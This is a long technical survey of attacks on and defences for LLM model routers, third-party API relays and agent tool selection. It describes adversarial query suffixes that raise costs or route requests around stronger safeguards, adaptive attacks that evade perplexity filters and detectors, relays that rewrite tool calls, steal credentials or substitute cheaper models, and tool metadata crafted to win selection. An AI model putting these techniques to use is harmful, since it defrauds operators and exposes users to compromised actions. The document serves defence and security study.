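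That limit depends on how much the router was saving. The next table applies Unify's two prices to the three services' starting shares.

| Strong model's share before the attack | Bill for 72 questions | Largest possible increase |
|---|---|---|
| 4% (as at OpenRouter) | $0.04 | 6 times |
| 49% (as at Unify) | $0.13 | 1.8 times |
| 82% (as at NotDiamond) | $0.19 | 1.2 times |

OpenRouter's actual increase was more than eightfold, because it used a different cheap model. The more money a router saves, the more its operator's costs can rise when it fails, so the operator should budget for the possibility that every query goes to the strong model.

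### Worse answers and weaker safeguards

Attackers can also push queries towards the weak model. This harms the user, and the attacker has to intercept the query and alter it before it reaches the router. A dishonest relay could do this, though it could also swap the model directly.

Zhang and colleagues tested such attacks on the four RouteLLM routers, with GPT-4o as the strong model and Mixtral 8x7B as the weak one. The worst result was for the matrix-factorisation router on school mathematics, where the attack diverted 95% of the queries that should have gone to GPT-4o and the system's score fell from 38% to 15%. In most other cases, fewer than 60% of attempts achieved the attacker's goal, and some sent more queries to the strong model instead. Zhang and colleagues suggest that almost any added text makes a query look more complex, so raising costs is easier than lowering quality.

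The matrix-factorisation router had been the hardest of the four to push towards the strong model on multiple-choice questions. A test in one direction is therefore weak evidence about the other, and a buyer should ask for both tests.

The third harm is a loss of safeguards, which happens when a request that the strong model would have refused reaches a model that refuses less reliably.

### Which products choose models automatically

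By late 2026, automatic model choice was a common feature of the platforms on which companies build AI applications. Microsoft's Foundry, Cloudflare's AI Gateway and Amazon Bedrock all offer it. *Latent-in-the-Middle* (2026) cites Bedrock's page on Intelligent Prompt Routing as of 2 November, and *MultiTurnRoute* (2026) lists a router for Hugging Face's chat interface. According to *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (Wang, White and colleagues, 2026), the coding tools Cursor and Factory choose a model at each turn of a session. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, came with a router that determines how much effort a question needs.

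These products choose models in different ways. OpenRouter's current router classifies the task and picks from the models that its customers called most often for such tasks in the past seven days. In 2024 it chose among three fixed models by the size, subject and complexity of the query, so the 2024 results do not describe the current router. The open-source vLLM Semantic Router assigns a query to a category and uses the model with the best record in that category. OrcaRouter keeps learning from the traffic it handles.

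*Route to Rome Attack* (Tang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer attack on several of these systems. The attacker sees only which model answered, which services usually disclose so that customers can check their bills. On OpenRouter, the attack raised the share of queries that went to expensive models from 27% to 74%, averaged over six sets of questions. The rise was 4 percentage points on one set and 77 on another. The average cost per token went up 2.7 times on one benchmark and 2.9 times on a second.

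Tang and colleagues also reran the 2025 attack. It had little effect on a research router called GraphRouter, which sent 64% of queries to strong models before the attack and 63% after. The newer attack raised the share to 87%, so GraphRouter would have passed a test that used only the older attack.

The evidence on GPT-5 is weaker, because ChatGPT did not show which model had answered. Tang and colleagues asked its automatic mode 50 questions with and without the added text. A language model judge preferred the answers to the altered questions 64% of the time, and their style was closer to GPT-5's slower "Thinking" mode. Both results are indirect evidence that the attack changed the route.

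### Routers that follow the topic

Other studies tested routers without an attacker, and their results help explain why the attacks work. In *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2025) collected easy questions that a weak model answers as well as a strong one. Three of the RouteLLM routers still sent at least 92% of the simple programming and arithmetic questions to the strong model. They had learned to treat code and mathematics as hard, even when the question was a single addition. Changing a query's apparent subject switched its route 98% of the time on average. Two routers on Amazon Bedrock sent only 24% and 7% of the easy programming exercises to the stronger model, but they sent about two-thirds of the simple arithmetic there.

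In August 2026, Wang and colleagues at Fastino Labs tested six commercial routers in 14 settings, using 800 questions from 17 benchmarks. They measured how closely the choice of model followed the difficulty of the question, on a scale where 1 means harder questions always go to stronger models and 0 means no relation. No router scored above 0.20. Most sent nearly all the questions from any one benchmark to the same model.

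Wang and colleagues compared six routers with a baseline that picks at random between two well-chosen models. For each router, they set the probability of picking each model so that the baseline's cost matched the router's. None of the routers was more accurate than the baseline, and the weakest was 10.5 percentage points less accurate.

A random choice also protects the budget. If the router picks the strong model with probability ε regardless of the query, no wording can change the expected share of queries sent to that model. An operator could therefore stop routing by content, keep the savings and remove the attack. The case for this is strongest when the two models perform similarly, as they did in this test, where Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash was only 1.6 points less accurate than Anthropic's Opus 5 at 4% of the cost. However, the test used only single questions in English, and an operator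 with a few difficult, important queries may still want a router designed to identify them.

The next table lists the published tests of some current products. Tests without an attacker measure only how well a router chooses a model, so they do not show whether it can withstand an attack.

| Product | Tests with an attacker | Tests without one |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter | Shafran and colleagues, on the 2024 version; Tang and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
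| NotDiamond | Shafran and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
| GPT-5's automatic mode | Tang and colleagues, indirectly | – |
| Microsoft Foundry | – | Wang and colleagues |
| Amazon Bedrock | – | Kassem and colleagues |
| vLLM Semantic Router | – | Wang and colleagues |

### Filters that look for hostile queries

One way to protect a content-based router is to put a filter in front of it, but the filter must cost less per query than the router saves. At Unify, routing saved about $0.10 on 72 questions compared with sending them all to GPT-4o, or roughly 0.14 cents per question. Shafran and colleagues therefore doubt that it is practical to have another language model inspect or rephrase every query. Rephrasing can also make the answers worse.

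Checking a query's perplexity takes less computation. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model, and a small, old model such as GPT-2 can compute it. The first attacks added text that looked like gibberish and had high perplexity. In one test on mathematics problems, a perplexity filter caught 97% of the altered queries and wrongly flagged 3% of the ordinary ones.

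Shafran and colleagues then tried an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence. At the same setting, the filter caught none of the altered queries. A different setting would not have helped much, because on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the filter averaged about 0.7 on the mathematics problems and between 0.50 and 0.55 on the other two benchmarks. Evading the filter reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 66% against the BERT router on multiple-choice questions, but only from 78% to 74% against matrix factorisation. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), a survey, reports that perplexity filtering fails to catch these inputs, but this is true only of the adapted ones.

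Even the original result is less useful than it sounds, because most real queries are not attacks. Suppose the router receives 100,000 queries and 1 in 1,000 is an attack.

| | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile queries | 100 | 97 |
| Honest queries | 99,900 | 2,997 |
| Total | 100,000 | 3,094 |

If 1 in 1,000 queries is hostile, only 97 of the filter's 3,094 alarms are correct, or about 3%. In a test set where half the queries are hostile, 97% of the same filter's alarms would be correct. For half the alarms to be correct at the 1 in 1,000 rate, the filter could wrongly flag only about 0.1% of honest queries.

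Blocking flagged queries would turn away 2,997 legitimate ones in this example. If the operator instead sends flagged queries to the weak model, those users may get somewhat worse answers, which many applications could tolerate.

RerouteGuard, a detector built by Zhang and colleagues, learns from examples to tell ordinary queries from altered ones. It compares each new query with four ordinary ones and blocks it if most of the comparisons find that the two are of different kinds. This takes nine milliseconds. In tests on simple queries, it reduced the attack success rate from over 90% to zero for all four routers. Two general-purpose safety filters either flagged nearly every ordinary query or did no better than guessing. A majority vote among the four routers gave no protection, because the same added text worked against most of them.

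Zhang and colleagues tested RerouteGuard against adaptive attacks. No attack succeeded when the attacker could see the router's and detector's scores, but between 26% and 32% succeeded when the attacker had full access to the internal workings of both. These are good results for a filter, but the same team designed the defence and the attacks, and an independent team might break it more often.

False alarms remain the harder problem. The paper gives the average false-alarm rate as below 2.5% in one place and below 4% in another. If 1 query in 1,000 were hostile and the detector caught every one, only about 4% of its alarms would be correct at a 2.5% rate, and about 2% at a 4% rate. On a separate set of 11,421 difficult but honest questions, the detector was 96% accurate, so it would have blocked roughly 450 questions of the kind that operators pay for a strong model to answer.

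### Spending caps and per-user limits

A spending cap works without having to recognise an attack. Ordinary software counts the queries that go to the strong model, or the money they cost, and once the limit is reached it sends further queries to the weak model or makes them wait. This enforces the policy n / q ≤ ε directly, whereas the threshold τ only makes it likely to hold.

A cap shared by all users limits the bill, but it lets an attacker make the service worse for other people. In a made-up example, a service handles 10,000 queries a day and allows 5,000 of them to use the strong model. An attacker sends 2,000 queries that all reach the strong model, which leaves 3,000 places for the 8,000 queries from honest users. At Unify's rate of 49%, the router would pick the strong model for 3,920 of those honest queries, so 920 of them get the weak model instead.

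Separate allowances for each user prevent this. Shafran and colleagues suggest watching for users whose queries reach the strong model unusually often, and adjusting each user's threshold to keep the share steady. They also point out weaknesses: some people ask hard questions, the system knows little about new users, and an attacker can keep opening new accounts. A small starting allowance that grows with an account's history would limit how much an attacker gains from each new account.

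Per-user monitoring can also lead an operator to blame the wrong person. In the office assistant described earlier, the router reads the whole conversation, including emailed quotes from pump companies. If text in a quote pushed every later step to the strong model, the purchasing manager would appear responsible for the extra cost. Shafran and colleagues left such indirect attacks to future work. An operator can prepare for them by recording which documents were in the conversation when the strong model's share of steps jumped.

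### Routing on trusted information

*Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) recommends choosing the model based on information the application controls, such as the type of task the calling program declares or the customer's account tier. In the office assistant, the developer could decide once that extracting prices always uses the cheap model and comparing quotes always uses the strong one. The text of a quote would then not affect the choice. This works well for agents, whose steps the developer often knows in advance, but less well for a chatbot that people may ask anything.

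The same paper warns about users who tell the router how to classify their message. Shafran and colleagues found that such instructions had little effect on the routers they tested. The danger is greater when the router is a general-purpose language model that follows instructions. Such a router should not be able to relax its own rules.

Some routers are retrained on records of their decisions in production, so an attacker who sends enough queries might bias a later version. Operators can limit this risk by checking the data before retraining and by running the new version on a fixed set of queries to see whether the share sent to each model has changed.

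### Adequate safeguards in every model

Caps and allowances protect the budget but do nothing for safety, and a cap can send more requests to the weak model. The remedy is to make every model in the pool safe enough to receive any request the application may get. Operators need this even if nobody attacks the router. When Kassem and colleagues gave routers a standard set of unaltered harmful requests, three open routers sent 52%, 92% and 96% of them to the weaker model. The two on Amazon Bedrock sent 31% and 90%.

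An operator could instead train a router to recognise risky requests and send them to the best-protected model. That makes safety depend on another classifier that reads untrusted text. *False Floors* (2026) argues that evaluations of such safety routing become unreliable when the mix of requests changes, which also disrupted the cost threshold described at the start of this section.

Testing every model's safeguards is practical only if the pool is small. Wang and colleagues counted 132 models available to NotDiamond's router and 187 to OrcaRouter, which used 96 of them in the test. They also found that even a router given the true difficulty of every question would have gained at most one percentage point in accuracy from having more than two models. An operator who cuts the pool to two or three models therefore loses almost no accuracy and can test each one's safeguards, repeating the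 tests whenever a provider updates a model.

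## Verifying model responses that pass through a relay

Encryption keeps outsiders from reading or changing traffic on its way to and from a relay, but it doesn't protect against the relay itself, which decrypts each request before forwarding it. The customer agreed to this by entering the relay's address in the application's settings. Checking the relay's identity more strictly doesn't help, because the check only proves the customer has reached the relay they chose.

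Relays also buy access from one another. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), a blog post about the study by Liu and colleagues, repeats their example of a developer who buys from a reseller. The reseller sends requests through an aggregator, which uses OpenRouter to reach the company that hosts the model. Each of these businesses can read and change the messages, but the developer chose only the reseller.

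### Altered prose and altered tool calls

In *Rewriting the Response Path*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divide a response into two parts, r = (x, c), where x is prose for a person to read and c contains the tool calls and other fields that determine what the agent does next. A person may notice that x looks wrong or decide to ignore it, but the agent acts on c as long as the format is valid. This is reasonable on a direct connection, where only the model could have produced c. When the response passes through a relay, the relay may have written c, and the agent cannot tell. Training the model to refuse harmful requests doesn't help, because the relay changes the response after the model has finished.

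In the office assistant described earlier, if a relay changed a sentence in the draft reply, the purchasing manager might notice. If the relay changed the tool call that searches the mailbox, the assistant could open emails unrelated to pumps, and the manager would see only the finished draft.

In *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested four coding agents, Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode, with 400 hand-made malicious changes to the responses they received. Without added protection, the agents stopped none of the attacks. A list of permitted commands and a second model that reviewed each response both helped, but neither stopped every attack.

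### What 428 relays did with test traffic

Liu and colleagues looked for relays that tamper with responses in practice. They bought access to 28 relays from sellers on Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. They registered an account on each relay and ran a coding agent through it in an isolated environment. They executed every tool call the relay returned and watched for unexpected network connections, file changes and programs. They also sent their own credentials through the relays, including AWS keys that reveal when someone uses them.

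| Behaviour | Paid relays (28) | Free relays (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed a tool call so that it ran an attacker's code | 1 | 8 |
| Did so only under certain conditions | 0 | 2 |
| Saw a planted AWS credential that someone later used | 0 | 17 |
| Saw the key to a planted Ethereum wallet that someone later emptied | 0 | 1 |

One of the two selective relays behaved normally for the first 50 requests. The other attacked only some of the sessions in which the agent ran commands without asking the user. Both would have passed a short test. A relay that altered one tool call in 1,000 at random would pass a test of 300 calls about 74% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74). A relay that attacks only in a particular situation passes every test that doesn't create that situation.

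The credential results are harder to interpret. *The Cost of Proxies* (2026), a commentary on the study, points out that the relay under test may not have stolen the key, since any relay further along the chain also saw it.

Two further experiments showed how traffic from apparently honest relays ends up with strangers. In the first, the researchers leaked an OpenAI key in online groups that relay operators use. Other people used the key for 100 million tokens of traffic, including more than seven sessions of the coding agent Codex. The researchers could not tell from the provider's logs whether these people were relay operators or unrelated users.

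In the second, the researchers set up poorly protected relays on 20 domains and 20 internet addresses. These decoys attracted more than 40,000 unauthorized access attempts, and then other operators began sending real customers' traffic through them. The decoys handled about two billion tokens, and 440 Codex sessions exposed 99 credentials to them. In 401 of those sessions (91%), the agent ran commands without asking. The developers behind these sessions could not see that their requests were passing through the decoys.

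### What the sample can show

The study shows that some relays attack their customers, but it does not measure how common this is among relays in general. Its sample came mostly from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and it left out enterprise and invitation-only services. Most of the free relays used one of two open-source programs.

The sample of paid relays is also very small. The observed rates were 3.6% for paid relays (one in 28) and 2% for free ones (eight in 400). Even if both groups had been random samples, the true rate could be from about 0.1% to 18% for paid relays and from 0.9% to 3.9% for free ones. The results therefore give no reason to think that paying for a relay makes it more or less safe.

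In a later study, reported in November 2026, Wu and colleagues screened 3,332 responses from 20 relays and confirmed no injected code. The relays had English websites and accepted card or PayPal payments. The test requests were also standalone and carried no credentials, so they might not have triggered an attack that activates only in a real agent session. The two studies are compatible, and neither gives a rate that a buyer could apply to a particular relay.

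### Altered code that passes its tests

Luo and colleagues measured how much damage an altered tool call can do before anyone notices. They ran their own relay on new-api, a popular open-source program, and used five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models fixed real bugs in Django, a framework for building websites. The relay then changed each fix so that it still fixed the bug but added a security weakness. They checked each result against the public tests a developer would run and a security test the developer would not have. They repeated the experiment on APPS, a set of programming exercises.

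| | Passed the public tests | Failed the hidden security test |
|---|---|---|
| Django, unaltered | 58.1% | 10.5% |
| Django, altered | 51.7% | 69.0% |
| APPS, unaltered | 65.4% | 0% |
| APPS, altered | 62.4% | 99.7% of those that passed the public tests |

The 69.0% figure for Django covers all 60 runs, including those where the code failed its public tests. Given the two figures for altered code, at least 21% of the runs must have passed the public tests and failed the security test (51.7 + 69.0 − 100 ≈ 21), but the true share could be much higher. The APPS result is clearer because it counts only solutions a developer would have accepted.

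The problem extends beyond code. On the Agent Security Bench, which covers ten other kinds of agent, altering one field led the agent to take the attacker's action in 89% of tasks, compared with 43% for direct prompt injection. Luo and colleagues caution that the rates are not directly comparable, because prompt injection has to get the model to comply and a relay does not.

Filters that look for suspicious content missed most of the altered code. The best one found 30% of the altered APPS solutions and 9% of the altered Django fixes, at a setting that wrongly flags 5% of unaltered code. The altered code was valid and looked ordinary, so the filters had little to detect. It could be identified by its origin, but none of the filters checked that.

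### Signing the tool calls

Luo and colleagues' remedy, sign-c, is a form of origin authentication. It adds a gateway on the provider's side and a small program, the shim, next to the customer's agent. A request and its response go through these steps:

1. The shim signs the request and sends it to the relay, which forwards it. The gateway checks the signature before the model sees the request.
2. The model answers. The gateway extracts the tool calls, in order, with each one's identifier, name and arguments. It adds the field that gives the reason the model stopped, and writes everything in a standard form, κ(c).
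3. The gateway signs a short record that ties these tool calls to this request.
4. The relay forwards the response with the signature. It can still read the fields it needs for routing, but it does not have the signing key.
5. The shim puts the tool calls it received into the same standard form and compares the result with the signed record. It passes them to the agent only if the signature is genuine and everything matches.

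The signed record is

b = ⟨s, t, H(κ(q)), H(κ(c))⟩,

where s identifies the session, t the turn within it, and q the request. H is a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. Changing the text changes the fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly find a second text with the same one. Because s, t and the request are part of the record, the relay cannot reuse a genuine response from an earlier turn.

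The signature covers the standard form of the message, which removes differences in field order and spacing. Relays routinely introduce these differences as they process a response. Signing the exact bytes of the whole message would be simpler, but any such change would make the signature fail and cause honest traffic to be rejected.

| Change made by the relay | Signature over the whole message | Signature over the tool calls |
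|---|---|---|
| Fields in a different order | Rejected | Accepted |
| Different spacing | Rejected | Accepted |
| Different wording in the prose | Rejected | Accepted |
| Different recipient in a tool call | Rejected | Rejected |
| Tool call added or removed | Rejected | Rejected |

Because of this choice, sign-c does not protect the prose, as the third row shows. An agent that runs code written in the body of the answer would need a signature that also covers the body.

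A relay might simply delete the signature so that the shim treats the response as an ordinary unsigned one. To prevent this, the shim must already have the provider's public key and a record that the provider always signs. It can fetch both directly from the provider's website, or they can be bundled with the shim if the customer's network allows traffic only through the relay. The shim then rejects any response without a signature, so the relay can only forward the genuine tool calls or visibly refuse service. This fails if the customer got the shim from the relay's operator, who could have changed the key.

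### What signing cost in the tests

The added work took a median of 2.97 milliseconds per call, or about 0.0167% of the median model response time of 17.8 seconds. The percentage would be higher for faster models, about 0.3% for a one-second response, but few users would notice three milliseconds.

The shim rejected every altered response and none of 694 honest ones. With that sample, the true rate of wrongful rejection could still be as high as about 0.4%. At that rate, an agent that makes 50 calls per task would have a response wrongly rejected in nearly one task out of five, so an operator should run a longer trial before relying on the result. The trial should include streamed responses and relays that convert between providers' formats, because Luo and colleagues tested only reordered fields and changed spacing.

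Guan (2026), in *AEX*, proposes a signing scheme for streamed responses, which arrive in many small pieces. The provider computes a running fingerprint,

chainᵢ = H(chainᵢ₋₁ ∥ Hᵢ),

where Hᵢ is the fingerprint of piece i together with its number, and ∥ means that one value follows the other. The chain starts from a fingerprint of the request. If a relay changes, drops or reorders a piece, the final value no longer matches the one the provider signed. The provider can also sign values along the way, so that the customer can check the first part of an answer before the rest arrives.

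*AEX* also allows for relays that are authorized to change a message, for example to remove personal data. Such a relay adds a signed receipt linking the version it received to the version it passed on. The customer can then see who changed the message, but still has to judge whether the change was acceptable. Guan has tested a prototype only against simulated services.

### The model in DKIM for email

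Luo and colleagues took the idea from DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), which deals with a similar problem in email, where messages pass through servers that can read and change them. Under DKIM, the sender's domain signs selected parts of each message and publishes its public key in the DNS, where the recipient's server looks it up. Servers along the way can add delivery information without invalidating the signature.

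The two schemes differ in two ways. DKIM's rules for tolerating small changes are suited to email, and a signature made under them would not survive the way relays reformat tool calls. DKIM alone also doesn't tell the recipient to expect a signature, so a message that has lost its signature looks like one that was never signed. The policy stored in the shim tells the recipient to expect one.

Neither kind of signature shows that the content is trustworthy. A spammer can sign spam using their own domain, and a provider will sign a tool call even if a prompt injection in a pump quote misled the model into making it. The signature on a tool call shows who sent it and that nobody altered it, but not that the action is a good one.

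Signing also needs the provider to act because, as with DNSSEC, one party has to sign the data and another has to check the signature. A single provider and its customers can still start without waiting for the rest of the industry.

### Relays in attested hardware

Xie and colleagues designed a relay, AEGIS, that needs nothing from the provider. The part of the relay that handles messages runs in an enclave, a section of a processor that even the machine's owner cannot read or modify. The hardware calculates and signs a fingerprint of the program in the enclave. A small program on the customer's side compares this fingerprint with that of a published, audited version and sends the message only if they match. The operator still chooses the provider account and handles billing, but sees only encrypted text and usage figures.

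This protects against theft as well as tampering. A signature on the response cannot stop a relay from copying a password in the request, although sign-c has an optional encryption layer to prevent this. AEGIS blocked every type of attack that Liu and colleagues describe and added about six milliseconds per request.

The guarantee depends on the hardware maker and on whoever audited the program. The fingerprint proves which program is running, but someone still has to read the program to know that it can be trusted. Xie and colleagues kept the part that handles messages to 851 lines so an auditor can check it. Their design does not cover physical attacks on the processor, and the operator can still see the length and timing of messages.

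At least one company, Phala, offers a commercial version. Its *Attested routing* describes a gateway that issues a signed receipt for each completed request. Phala warns customers in the documentation that the word "verified" in a receipt proves nothing unless they also check the receipt's signature and the gateway's attestation.

### Controls on the customer's side

Customers who cannot get signatures or an attested relay can still check tool calls before running them. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* reports how three such controls performed when Liu and colleagues evaluated them on artificial data.

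A policy gate blocks risky commands unless they use approved websites and software packages. It stopped all 1,000 attack samples and wrongly blocked 1% of 1,000 harmless commands. An adaptive attack got past it every time. The gate is therefore useful against careless attackers, and its value depends on how narrow the approved list is.

Anomaly screening scores each tool call by how unusual it looks. It flagged 89% of the simplest alterations and about half of the subtler ones, but also 6.7% of unaltered calls. An agent that makes 50 unaltered calls per task would therefore set off three or four false alarms each time. When the researchers lowered the false-alarm rate to 1%, the screen caught 43.5% of the simplest alterations and almost none of the alterations that swapped one software package for another.

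A transparency log records each request and response, and nobody can edit the log later. After an incident, the customer can use it to find out which sessions went through a bad relay and which credentials to replace, but it does not prevent attacks. Each entry takes about 1.26 kilobytes, so a million entries fit in 1.3 gigabytes. The customer has to keep the log where the relay's operator cannot reach it, and should remove secrets before storing anything.

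| Defence | Who has to act | Does it stop altered tool calls? | Does it hide secrets from the relay's operator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct connection to the provider | Customer | Yes, there is no relay | Yes |
| Signed tool calls | Provider and customer | Yes | Only with added encryption |
| Attested relay | Relay operator and customer | Yes, within that relay | Yes |
| Policy gate | Customer | Only those that break its rules | No |
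| Anomaly screening | Customer | Some | No |
| Transparency log | Customer | No | No |

Connecting directly is the simplest of these options and is often possible. For customers who need a relay, requiring a person to approve risky commands gives some protection, though the decoy study suggests that many developers turn approval off.

### Whether providers sign their responses

No major provider appears to sign tool calls as of late 2026. Liu and colleagues found none in April, and a rewritten version of *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* repeated the finding in October. In August, Flores (2026) wrote in *AIRP Provenance Seal and Register*, a proposed internet standard, that the recipient of a response cannot establish which model produced it. *Feature Request*, a post on OpenAI's forum, asks OpenAI and Anthropic to sign every reply so that relays cannot change it. These sources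 don't rule out private signing arrangements with large customers, so a buyer should ask the provider.

Some smaller companies do sign their responses. According to EigenLabs' *Verify Signature*, every response from its EigenAI service carries a signature that covers the model's name, the prompt and the output. This suggests that signing is technically feasible for large providers too, but they would bear the cost while much of the benefit would go to customers who chose to buy through someone else. *Toward Trustworthy LLM Router Ecosystems* addresses this problem by proposing protections in stages, each of which immediately benefits those who adopt it.

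### The LiteLLM compromise

Some companies avoid unknown operators by running relay software themselves, but they then depend on whoever supplies it. LiteLLM is a widely used open-source relay program. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of it, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the main public collection of Python software. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malicious code searched for passwords, cloud credentials and other keys and sent them to the attackers. A relay is a valuable target for such theft because it holds the keys to all its owner's provider accounts.

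Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, explain that the attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's build system ran without fixing which version to use. When attackers compromised Trivy, the build system ran the bad version in an environment that also contained the password for publishing new releases. GitLab's *GHSA-5mg7-485q-xm76* (2026) gives the same cause. Some reports, including Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*, instead attribute the breach to "dependency confusion", in which a build system picks up an attacker's package by mistake.

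Accounts also differ on how long the bad versions were available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC. NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* puts the quarantine at 13:38, three hours after the upload. LiteLLM tells anyone who installed or upgraded the package with pip before 16:00 that day to check whether they are affected, and that longer period is the safer one for operators to use.

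The attack did not affect users of LiteLLM's official Docker image, which packages the program with everything it needs, because the image specifies exact versions of its components. The company has since separated security scans from publishing, begun replacing permanent passwords with short-lived ones, and started signing its Docker images so users can check their origin. Signed model responses would not have helped, because the attackers stole credentials from the machine itself.

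Operators also have to patch ordinary security flaws. In October 2026 a public database added eleven security notices about LiteLLM, most of which had been public since June. One flaw let any logged-in user make the relay send its provider keys to an address the user chose. LiteLLM had released fixes in August. Pinning the relay to one version protects against a malicious update but delays fixes like these, so an operator needs a routine for checking and installing new versions.

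### Substituted models and inflated usage

A relay can also cheat without altering a tool call, by using a cheaper model than the customer paid for or by overstating the number of tokens. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audited unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. In one case, answers sold as GPT-5 matched the profile of GLM-4-9B, a much cheaper model. According to Guan, the audit found that 17 such services appeared in 187 research papers and that about 46% of the tested endpoints failed an identity check.

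Wu and colleagues compared 20 relays with the official services for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. They asked each model 25 difficult questions, five times each. Seven of the ten relays that charged less than the official service gave noticeably different results from it for at least one model, compared with two of the ten that charged the same or more. This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07). On one of the cheaper relays, the model sold as Opus 5 answered 70% of the questions correctly, compared with 99% for the official one.

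A wrong answer does not prove that the relay swapped the model, because the relay may have changed the instructions or settings. A good score does not rule out a swap either. Wu and colleagues simulated a relay that replaced some of Astra's answers with those of GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model. Their test detected the substitution in 4% of cases when the relay replaced a quarter of the answers and in 78% when it replaced half. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes a method for estimating first how many questions an audit needs and then what share of the traffic a known substitute is handling.

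Testing a relay once is not enough. When Wu and colleagues repeated their test on 35 combinations of relay and model 11 to 18 days later, seven results changed. Four relays returned tool calls in the first round even though the request had disabled tools, but none did so in the second. An application should therefore enforce its own tool permissions and discard any calls it did not allow.

Billing is easier to check. Wu and colleagues sent identical requests to the relays and to the official services and compared the input token counts they reported. Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more tokens than the official services. If input tokens cost $5 per million, 60,000 extra tokens would add $0.30 to each request, or $15 to a task with 50 calls. The relay may have added hidden instructions or changed the count, and the customer cannot tell which. At the six services that let customers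 read their balance, the charges matched the reported usage exactly. A bill that agrees with the price list can still be too high, however, as one of those services had reported extra tokens and charged for them.

*AEX* can protect more of a response than sign-c can. Because sign-c's signed record omits token counts and the model's name, it would not expose a false bill. It might also miss a swap between two models from the same provider if that provider used one key for both. *AEX* can cover the complete response, including both fields, so a relay could not change them unnoticed. The customer would still have to trust the provider's figures, and *Token Inflation* (2026) shows that a dishonest provider can overstate usage and still pass existing audits of token counts.

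## Choosing agents and tools whose descriptions may be false

A signature on a tool call proves which provider sent it, but by then the model has already chosen the tool. It usually bases that choice on text written by the tool's supplier: a name, a description and a parameter schema, which lists the inputs the tool accepts. *Attractive Metadata Attack* (2025) models the choice as

t* = arg max S(q, O, P, Meta(t)).

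The agent picks the tool t with the highest score S. The score depends on the user's query q, the agent's observations O, the system message P and the tool's metadata Meta(t), but not on the tool's code. Two tools with the same metadata therefore get the same score, even if one of them steals data.

Orchestrators choose agents in much the same way. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, a standard for communication between agents, lets agents work together based on the capabilities they declare, without having to reveal their plans or tools.

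An internet router also relies on an unchecked claim when it accepts a neighbour's route announcement. But an address block has a registered holder, who can publish a record of which network may announce it. An ability such as comparing quotes has no owner, so no registry could record who is entitled to claim it. Missing traffic also tends to expose a false route, whereas an agent that can't do what its supplier claims may still return a plausible answer.

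### How wording changes the choice

Many applications connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), whose main software kits developers download nearly half a billion times a month. Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, measured how each part of a tool's metadata affects its chance of selection. They gave five models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, requests that several tools could serve equally well, and changed one part of the metadata at a time. Because models often favour whichever tool comes first, they rotated the order and estimated both effects together:

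Pr(tool i) = exp(βxᵢ + γᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βxⱼ + γⱼ).

Here xᵢ is 1 if tool i has the altered metadata and 0 if not, β is the effect of the alteration, and γᵢ is the effect of the tool's place in the list. With three identical tools and no order effect, each has a 33% chance of being chosen. Among the statistically clear results, the median effect of altering the server's name was β = 1.48, which would raise one tool's chance to e^1.48 / (e^1.48 + 2) ≈ 69%. The median for the parameter schema was β = 3.82, which would raise it to 96%.

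Longer descriptions also made a tool more likely to be chosen. Of 30 comparisons between a brief description and one that also explained the tool's inputs or results, 21 showed a clear difference, all in favor of the fuller description. Internet routers also choose the more specific route, but they follow a fixed rule, whereas models learn their preferences in training, and those preferences vary from model to model.

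The models did use the metadata to judge whether a tool suited the request. When a request needed a copy sent to a second person and only one email tool supported this, all five models chose that tool, even when it came second in the list. This is sensible if the metadata is accurate. All the tools in the experiment had accurate descriptions, but a supplier who falsely claimed a needed feature might gain the same advantage.

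The order of the tools mattered most when they were otherwise similar. In one test with two tools that differed only in their names, all five models picked the first one in 92% to 100% of trials. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release notes, the current MCP specification has servers list their tools in a fixed order so that applications can cache the list. An operator who wants to remove the advantage of coming first has to shuffle the list in the application and lose some of the caching.

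Other researchers have tried to manipulate the choice of tool. Li, Qiao and Gao report that Faghih and colleagues showed in a peer-reviewed 2025 paper that editing a tool's description can increase its use more than tenfold. *ToolTweak* (2025) describes an attack that changes tools' names and descriptions and works across different agents.

An attacker can get an agent to run a hostile tool alongside a popular one, rather than in place of it, by describing the hostile tool as something the popular one depends on. In *Les Dissonances*, presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, Li, Cui and colleagues tested this on 66 real tools from LangChain and Llama-Index, two frameworks for building agents. They could get the agent to run a hostile tool alongside at least 75% of them. In 72% of those cases the hostile tool could collect information from other tools, and in 68% it could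 corrupt their information. The existing protections they tried were ineffective.

These figures measure what an attacker could do once a developer has installed the hostile tool, not how common hostile tools are. A developer could realistically install one, though, because the frameworks let developers import tools in bundles and some platforms host tools without vetting them.

### A test with swapped identity labels

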